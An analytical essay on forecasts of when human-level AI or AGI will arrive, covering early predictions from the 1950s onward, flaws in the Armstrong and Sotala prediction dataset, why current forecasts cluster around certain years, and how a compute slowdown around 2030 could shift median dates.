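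The delay's implications for AGI depend on its cause. Amodei told Patel that the models are improving quickly but companies need time to adopt them, because legal departments have to approve a tool, someone has to change the security permissions, and old software needs rewriting. His best evidence is Claude Code, which is equally easy for any programmer to install, yet start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do.

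Patel replied that people use slow adoption as an excuse for what models can't do. He argued that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already done the job well. Companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, and he thinks employers would have found a way to use AI instead if it could do those jobs.

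The evidence supports both explanations, slow adoption and missing abilities. Small firms' head start with Claude Code can't come from the model, since all the firms use the same one. But the growing number of bugs and incidents suggests that agents' work still needs a lot of human attention even where companies have adopted them. Stanford HAI (2026) similarly reports that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of real-world computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%, while AI still lagged at planning over many steps and at financial analysis. A forecast of when AGI will be possible needs no change if slow adoption is the main cause, but if missing abilities are, the test scores make AGI look closer than it is.

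### Why one or two good years prove little

So far, accuracy on 2025 forecasts hasn't distinguished people who expect AGI soon from those who expect it later. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group had predicted higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the later group's slight lead could easily be due to chance.

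One reason is that the two camps can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Another is that neither camp expects AGI in the next year or two with much confidence, so its absence is weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within two years, another gives it 3%, and a reader trusts them equally. The first has then given two years without AGI an 80% chance, and the second 97%. If those two years pass without AGI, the first forecaster's share of the reader's trust should fall from 50% to 80 / (80 + 97), or 45%.

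A clear miss on a specific question counts for less than people tend to assume. Redwood Research treated Amodei's forecast about code as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. The analyst who checked the forecast had expected it to fail. He estimated that he had earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. This result is useful for judging Amodei's next prediction about code, but much less useful for judging his date for AI that can match Nobel Prize winners.

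Judging whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, takes many questions. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels in four areas. It did so in three and dropped the fourth from its framework. The median forecasts for those three were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting on its own. A common score takes the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, so lower is better:

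(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents know nothing about AI risk. If they had said 40% instead of 30% for the second area, they would have comfortably beaten 0.25. More questions about the same year would help less than independent ones, because a single advance, such as the reasoning models of late 2024, can raise the scores on all the tests at once.

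Track records for long-range forecasts are even harder to build. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to judge people by, and that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models score close to the maximum. Probably nobody will still be running today's tests in 2035, so a forecast of their scores for that year couldn't be checked.

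Forecasters can agree on how a forecast has done so far and still disagree widely about what comes next. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters had studied the same evidence and agreed on how *AI 2027* was doing. That record led Kokotajlo to move his date for the Automated Coder by only one month. His median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland differed far more on the date by which they were 90% confident the milestone would arrive, which Lifland and colleagues report as April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

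## Have predictions always put human-level AI about twenty years away?

Predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, so many of them have had time to fail. An old complaint is that human-level AI has always been about twenty years away. If that is true, today's dates may reflect forecasters' habits rather than their knowledge of AI.

### The first predictions

Some of the field's founders expected human-level AI within about two decades. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, found that this one is less bold in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so his prediction falls short of HLMI.

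Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation is often repeated, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", so it is best not to count the quotation among Minsky's predictions.

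The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions fit the complaint best. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away. The milestones differ a little, but between 1959 and 1970 his predicted date moved about 15 years later and so stayed roughly twenty years away.

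Most of Good's colleagues were more cautious. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the median answer to be 50 years, but notes that there seem to have been only five options, so someone who thought 35 years may have chosen 50. Spreading the middle group evenly between 20 and 50 years would put the median at about 42, still twice the supposed twenty years. Fifty years from the poll was 2022, when ESPAI's respondents put HLMI about 37 years away.

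Little is known about the poll's methods, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. But there is little sign of anyone predicting AI in twenty years in the period after the poll. Muehlhauser's impression is that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. A later search of the literature found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992.

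### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known evidence for the twenty-year pattern comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper used a database of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected. Of these, 95 included a timeline for human-level AI.

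Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if she gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he took the median date. For vague phrases such as "within thirty years", he judged the year from the surrounding text. Some forecasts concerned systems slightly below human level and others concerned superintelligence, but he didn't adjust their dates because the two kinds were about equally common.

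This coding step can change the results. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that Armstrong's rules could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. By the same logic, the rules could turn "within forty years" into a prediction of twenty, so the coding may have produced some of the pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert and 13 of the 33 others, or 36% of the total. That is a clear peak for a ten-year window, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it. Seven were for dates after 2100. Even without those, the standard deviation (a measure of the spread around the average date) was 26 years (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014, *The errors,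 insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*).

The 2012 paper criticises forecasters both for disagreeing with one another and for tending to predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away. These criticisms can't both apply to everyone, because if all forecasters predicted twenty years, forecasts made at the same time would mostly agree. At most, a large minority of forecasters tended to predict twenty years.

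Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The distances were spread much as in the full set, and they concluded that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this reasoning is faulty, because short predictions have more time to fail. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, the count would be:

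| Distance predicted | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 3 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 |

Half of these forecasters' failed predictions are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all their predictions, even though their habits never changed. So if failed predictions look just like the full set, the older and newer predictions must have differed. Fifteen failures are too few to judge the resemblance well, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

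### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. A column labelled "expert authority" recorded how the person had arrived at the date, and it seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. The label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the paper's number of experts, and Sotala agreed that it had probably been misread as identifying experts.

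Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, was classed as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Grace saw only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, but thought they were enough to make the comparison uninformative.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' line of work. "AGI researchers" here means people who were working specifically on general intelligence, at the time a small group outside mainstream AI.

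| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He concluded that every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. That seems right for AGI researchers and futurists. But the percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would mean that other AI researchers made six predictions in this range and five for more than 75 years, a very slight preference. The overall share is also less striking than in 2012, because the same 36% now covers a window about 50% wider.

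Predictions do differ between groups of forecasters when the groups are sorted properly. AI Impacts compared predictions made since 2000 and found that the median predicted date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. As with the staff of AI companies, AGI researchers may give earlier dates because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that work, rather than because they know more.

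### Whose predictions survive

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Of the 65 predictions left after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, Muehlhauser counted five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had close ties to that circle of futurists. He suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a rather different set.

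Someone with an exciting date also has more reason to publish it. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers don't include a prediction of when human-level AI will come, and doubters may have kept quiet. AI Impacts compared published predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys' dates were roughly a decade later. The groups were small and hard to match, but the direction of the difference is consistent with people mainly publishing their more surprising views.

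The cleaned data only weakly support the word "always". How far away forecasters put human-level AI hardly depends on when they made the prediction (the correlation is 0.13), but most of the predictions date from the same two decades. The median is 30 years, not twenty, and all six predictions from before 1980 are shorter than that. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of this would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The field's founders were probably unusually hopeful, and later forecasters gave themselves more time.

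### AI before I die

Some people also suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. Each date reportedly matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

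Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. If the law held, most of the results would be close to zero, but only 12, or 22%, were within five years of zero. As a rough comparison, about 17% would be that close if the results were spread evenly over the 60 years around zero.

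AI Impacts used a simpler test that doesn't require guessing when anyone will die. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, older people should expect it sooner. Someone of 30 who expects to live to 80 would say 50 years, and someone of 60 would say 20. In the cleaned data, the correlation between people's age and the number of years they predicted until AI was −0.017, practically zero.

The law may still hold for uploading, which would save a person from death much more directly than human-level AI would. A weaker version of the law is that many people expect AI at some point in their lifetimes. Minsky said in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass us "within our lifetime", but at that age the phrase covers half a century, so there is little reason to find his prediction suspicious.

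Other kinds of wishful thinking could affect the predicted dates without making them vary with the forecaster's age. For instance, people who think AI will end poverty might expect human-level AI early, whatever their age. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

### A shrinking distance

ESPAI's four rounds are a better test of the constant-distance claim than a collection of public statements. If researchers always said that HLMI was *N* years away, the forecast date would move one year later every year. The table compares the dates given by Portfolio with the dates researchers would have given if they had kept to their first answer of 45 years.

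| Round | Years to even odds of HLMI | Date | Date at a constant 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 2061 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 37 | 2059 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 24 | 2047 | 2068 |
| 2024 | 18 | 2042 | 2069 |

In eight years, the predicted wait for HLMI fell by 27 years. Eight of those 27 years are just the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers moving the date earlier than 2061. If they had kept predicting the same wait, the date would have moved eight years later.

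The predicted time until full automation of labour has also varied, rising from 120 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022 and then falling to 74 in 2024.

Even a constant distance wouldn't have proved that researchers were answering from habit. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. To be consistent, she should say every year that it has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. AI Impacts makes the more general point that, for some reasonable starting beliefs, the expected wait stays the same as time passes. But such a forecaster would have learned nothing from decades of research to make her think AI was nearer or further away.

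ESPAI's respondents have evidently changed their minds in response to something, which counts against a fixed habit of putting human-level AI about twenty years away. But they may have reacted too strongly. Excitement after ChatGPT's release would shorten their forecasts just as well as good evidence would.

Well-informed people have been wrong about AI progress before. In 1955 Minsky, Claude Shannon and two colleagues proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the plan would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, because some of the four had built computers, the plan divided the problem into parts, and machines were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled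 people could do. But tasks that people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, proved extremely hard for computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, judged the prospects much more accurately in 1965.

The newest ESPAI figure also gives some support to the view that people habitually put human-level AI about twenty years away. Researchers' earlier answers of 45 and 37 years were far outside the 16-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common, but their latest two, 24 and 18 years, are inside it. Researchers may have followed the evidence and happened to arrive in that range, or they may have only now picked up the habit. A survey in 2030 would help to separate these explanations. Researchers who still expected human-level AI in 2042 would answer 12 years, while those who habitually answered 18 would move the date to 2048.

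## Why do current forecasts bunch around the same years?

AGI forecasts seem to fall into three groups: the late 2020s from company leaders and trend models, the early 2030s from Metaculus, and the 2040s or 2050 from surveys and expert panels. If people working separately reach the same few years, their agreement seems to be evidence for those years, unless something other than knowledge of AI explains it.

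The table lists the main medians. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, is the source for Kokotajlo's 2030 date and the dates for Patel, Ord and Erdil.

| Median | Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder |
| August 2028 | Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI |
| January 2030 | Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder |
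| 2030 | Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| 2032 | Patel | By early 2026 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does |
| October 2032 | Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI |
| 2038 | Ord | Early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology |
| 2042 | ESPAI | December 2024 | HLMI |
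| 2045 | Erdil | By early 2026 | Full automation of remote work |
| 2047 | LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 |
| 2050 | LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 |
| 2098 | ESPAI | December 2024 | FAOL |

The three groups look clear if we count only surveys, panels and platforms, but the early-2030s group is then a single Metaculus question. Adding individuals' forecasts mostly fills the gaps. The longest remaining gap before 2050 runs from late 2032 to 2038, and even that may not be empty, because Benjamin Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026.

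The early dates also cluster because AGI can't arrive before today. Forecasters who expect it soon have only a few years to choose from, while sceptics have the rest of the century. Forecasts of two and four years from now differ by a factor of two, as do forecasts of 20 and 40 years, but the first pair are two years apart and the second pair are 20 years apart.

The forecasts form groups partly because they are about different milestones. The LEAP experts are among the early forecasters for eight-hour software tasks (2030) but among the late ones for AGI (2050). Different milestones are not the only reason, though, because forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra gave very different medians for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

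Medians make the groups look more separate than they are. Ord points out that the three curves from 2023 had the same shape, an early peak and a long tail, stretched by different amounts, and that they overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's newer curve for expert-level AI gives a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037, while the researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round, whose median was 2047, gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. These two forecasts therefore overlap substantially. Leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 all had 80% ranges at least 50 years wide, so a three-year gap between medians means little.

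What remains to explain is some crowding around 2030, a looser gathering between 2042 and 2050, and a tendency for dates to move together.

### Round numbers and preset horizons

People asked to name a year usually pick a round one. ESPAI asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI and FAOL to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Adamczewski lists the low, median and high answers, and 16 of those 18 numbers are multiples of five. The median answers for FAOL were 40, 70 and 100 years.

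When many respondents give the same answer, the median is slow to move. Suppose 40% of respondents say less than 20 years, 25% say exactly 20 and 35% say more. The median is 20, and it would stay there even if nearly a tenth of the respondents switched from more than 20 years to less.

The organisers' choice of horizons could have a similar effect. Half of ESPAI's respondents give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years instead of naming a year. Someone with no firm view may take those numbers as a hint about the sensible range. The year 2030 has also become a standard horizon. LEAP's scenarios end in 2030, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines limits on chips and data up to that year. A reader who keeps seeing "by 2030" in questions may start to expect something to happen that year.

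Neither rounding nor the choice of horizons affects answers enough to produce the groups. Rounding to the nearest ten moves an answer by at most five years, so it can't turn 2032 into 2047. ESPAI's published dates don't fall a round number of years after the survey, because AI Impacts averages whole curves. Respondents' answers can also imply dates beyond the horizons they are given. For FAOL, the longest horizon was 50 years, and the median respondent gave only a 10% chance by then.

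### The same evidence, counted many times

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that people make independently, but not errors that they share. Suppose that every forecast has an error of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that any two errors have the same correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent forecasts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the correlated ones are worth:

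m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasts are worth | 1,580 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last column uses the number of respondents in the latest ESPAI round. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their answers would make them equivalent to about ten independent respondents. For any correlation ρ, that equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer.

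Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AGI, because the errors can't be measured until the outcome is known. The amount of disagreement between forecasters doesn't reveal it either. If every researcher relies on a test that makes AGI look ten years closer than it is, their forecasts can still differ as much as before, but the average will be ten years too early.

Several forecasts rely on the same evidence, so they could share an error. The AI Futures Project's models, Anthropic's extrapolation and Todd's 80,000 Hours article all use METR's time horizon, which Todd extends to month-long tasks in 2028. Todd also uses the AI Futures Project's projection of coding uplift and Anthropic's staff surveys. His article is a useful synthesis, but readers who treat it as independent of those sources count some of the same measurements twice.

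The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is inconsistent about whether forecasting methods are independent. Its summary treats surveys, prediction markets and computing models as independent, and so takes their shared movement towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn, more convincingly, that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also describe a circle in which the companies that make the boldest forecasts also invest the most, and the forecasts and investments then seem to confirm each other.

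If METR's measurements are sound, all forecasters should use them, and their forecasts will be better for it. People who share evidence can still reach different dates. LEAP's panellists had METR's latest figure when they answered, and the median expert still said 2050. Shared evidence therefore explains why forecasts move together better than it explains which dates they give.

### Following a published date

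Forecasters may also move towards dates that others have already published. They sometimes do this without noticing (anchoring) and sometimes on purpose (herding). They may herd because being wrong is less embarrassing when others are wrong too.

Even when forecasters defer to each other sensibly, their published dates can agree more closely than their evidence does. Suppose three people have separate evidence that points to 2030, 2040 and 2050. The first publishes 2030. The second gives equal weight to that date and her own, and publishes 2035. The third averages the two published dates with his own 2050 and publishes 2038. The published dates span eight years instead of 20, and they average 2034 instead of 2040 because the first person's evidence influenced all three.

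Some forecasters try to limit how much other people's opinions influence the forecasts they state. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said they gave probabilities closer to their own view "to avoid deference cascades". When they allowed for other people's opinions, their probability distribution was wider and had a later median. Most forecasters don't say whether their numbers allow for other people's opinions.

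In at least one case, two forecasters used the same curve. Todd drew an illustrative curve for AGI, and according to Ord, Patel reproduced it in his own post and said it pretty much represented his uncertainty. Patel may have already held that view, but their curves are hardly separate pieces of evidence.

Ord's advice would also bring forecasts together. He argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, everyone should adopt a wide probability curve of roughly the same shape. That is good advice for making plans, but if every forecaster followed it, their median dates would converge without anyone learning anything new about AI.

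A forecast date can influence when the event happens, as well as what other forecasters predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule that the industry planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An AI company that hires staff and orders chips to meet a 2028 target may likewise make arrival in 2028 more likely.

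The evidence that herding has shaped AGI dates is thin. There seems to be no published experiment that showed an AGI date to some AI forecasters but not others and compared their answers. ESPAI randomly assigned question formats and found that the numbers in a question can shift answers by many years, but this doesn't show that other people's forecasts have the same effect. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence against herding. Its superforecasters and subject experts discussed AI risk for months and could have copied one another, but they still disagreed substantially at the end.

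### Who gets counted

People end up in a group of forecasters for reasons that are often related to the dates they give. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says company leaders are obviously selected to be bullish about AI, in addition to having an interest in raising money. Wider surveys of researchers reduce this problem by including academics who don't work on AGI. If each group attracts people with similar views, the forecasts will form several bunches, one around each group's typical date.

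Superforecasters are selected differently. Todd, replying to comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, gave little weight to their 2022 forecasts because they had qualified by predicting near-term political events, and that skill may not carry over to a new technology decades away. He added that their forecasts of computing power had been very wrong.

When the forecasting company FutureSearch wanted to plot how well-known people's AGI dates had changed, it found that most famous people in AI either don't make specific predictions or don't update them. So the forecasters the press can follow from month to month are a small group who enjoy forecasting, and many of them read one another's work.

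It can be hard to tell whether forecasts cluster because of selection or habit. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected that technology executives always predict the breakthrough is the same number of years away. Demis Hassabis's forecasts since early 2025 don't fit that pattern. In January 2025 he said AGI was "probably 3–5 years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he said two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029, so his estimate has shortened roughly as fast as time has passed. His forecast changed more between autumn 2024, when he said "as soon as 10 years", and January 2025.

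The objection to selection as an explanation is that it doesn't always appear where it should. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, although their professions select for very different things. Company leaders may also be early because they know more. 80,000 Hours notes that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, and guesses that they are too optimistic by perhaps only a few years. (80,000 Hours has a filter of its own, since it encourages people to take up careers in reducing AI risk.)

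Separating the effect of selection from that of knowledge would require asking several groups the same AGI question at the same time. Karger and colleagues did this for AI's economic effects, surveying economists, company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public.

### If computing growth slows around 2030

Forecasts may also bunch around the same years because of limits on AI progress itself. Progress depends on computing power and research staff, and neither can keep growing at its present pace for long. AGI is most likely to arrive while both are still growing fast, so if it hasn't come by the early 2030s, the wait could be long.

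In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd says the computing power available for training and running AI now triples every year. Part of that growth came from switching factory capacity from phone chips to AI chips. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so once that share doubles, growth will depend on building new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print the circuits onto chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks that from 2029, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), and the ninefold growth that now takes two years would take nearly five.

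Electricity and staff could run short as well. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and the world doesn't have enough researchers for many more increases of that size.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see how each stage performs before they pay for the next. In September 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030 on the existing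 trend, but around 2035 with these delays. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be much smaller.

Two other limits arrive even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, after which developers will have little reason to lengthen them. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026, and argues that this pace can't last past 2028.

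To turn a slowdown in computing into a delay for agents, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model. They assume that an agent's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, which also takes computing power. Both the horizon and computing power have grown at steady rates, so under these assumptions

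growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the horizon. At OpenAI the two had grown at nearly the same rate, with the horizon doubling every seven months. If computing growth fell to Todd's 56% a year, the doubling time would rise to about 19 months.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and the slowdown delays 80% success by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining improvement comes after the slowdown. To check their forecasting model, they compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with computing power roughly in line with the forecasting model, with some levelling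 off at the top. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

The trend they start from is now out of date. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, agents reach month-long tasks in 2027, before any of these limits has much effect. So the same slowdown can delay one forecast by many years and leave another unchanged.

Forecasters who disagree about the chance of AGI in the next few years can have medians a decade apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has an 8% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2031 and a 3% chance in each later year. The chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031 is 0.92⁵, or 66%. Multiplying by 0.97 for each later year brings this below 50% in 2041, so her median is 2041. If she raised the 8% to 15%, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 would be 0.85⁵, or 44%, and her median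 would be 2031.

| Yearly chance, 2027–2031 | Chance of AGI by end of 2031 | Median, if 3% a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 2048 |
| 8% | 34% | 2041 |
| 10% | 41% | 2037 |
| 12% | 47% | 2033 |
| 15% | 56% | 2031 |
| 20% | 67% | 2030 |

Two forecasters who put the annual chance at 8% and 15% don't disagree much about the next few years, yet their median dates are ten years apart. Without the slowdown, the gap would be only four years, because a steady 8% gives a median of 2035.

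The same arithmetic makes forecasts bunch. Suppose 17 forecasters each give a different yearly chance, from 4% to 20% in one-point steps, that stays the same from 2027 to 2031. Eight of them have a median in 2030 or 2031, and the other nine have medians scattered between 2033 and 2048. An expected slowdown can therefore explain why forecasts bunch just before it and spread thinly afterwards, but not why they would bunch again in the 2040s.

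Todd's own rough numbers follow this logic. Assuming no major pause, he gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that these estimates can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. In the table above, a shift of that size is enough to move a median from one decade to the next.

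### Could progress outrun the slowdown?

The most important reply is that better algorithms could make up for scarcer chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more hardware, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments wouldn't prevent it. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes this won't happen. Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, rejects the idea, mostly because he expects the need for experiments and real-world data to hold research back. The economic trends he follows suggest that full automation of remote work is about a decade away, but he expects those trends to slow by default, which helps explain his median of 2045.

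METR's findings at Anthropic slightly favour Forethought's side, since progress there seems to have sped up without faster growth in training runs. But Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, so the findings don't show what AI researchers could achieve once that growth slows, which is the case in dispute.

Another reply is that enough money will remove the bottlenecks. Frontier AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and 80,000 Hours calculates that if revenue keeps more than tripling every year, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has spent $150 billion on plant and equipment in five years, which is little compared with revenue on that scale. Money does shorten some delays. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one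 to two years is typical. It's less clear that money can speed up the building of chip factories or ASML's machines, and revenue will grow that fast only if AI keeps improving in the meantime.

Companies have also found new ways to improve their models when old ones became less effective, most recently in 2024, when the focus shifted from making models bigger to training them to reason. Todd expects companies to find at least one more by 2030. But he also expects researchers to need more computing power and more colleagues to keep finding them, so this argument partly depends on continued growth in both, which is in doubt.

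Finally, the slowdown may not come on schedule. Epoch AI estimated that chip production by 2030 could support a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The top of that range is 60 times the bottom, or about three years of growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year. There is little sign of a sharp slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than during the surge of 2023 but still far above 56%.

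### What traces have these causes left?

Each of these causes should produce a different pattern in the forecasts. Rounding should make answers cluster at round numbers, and they clearly do in ESPAI's raw data. The evidence is weaker for calendar years. LEAP's experts gave medians of 2030 and 2050, while its superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047. The superforecasters spent about twice as long on each survey, so they may have rounded less, but four medians are too few to establish that.

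If forecasters share evidence, their dates should move together after important news. This has happened at least twice in two years. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. Metaculus's date for the first general AI followed a similar path. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls recording a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before, but opinion swung back before he could publish it. However, Ord gave the same median, 2038, in an August interview with Wiblin as he had in early 2026. Joint movement fits shared evidence well, but forecasters copying one another would produce much the same pattern.

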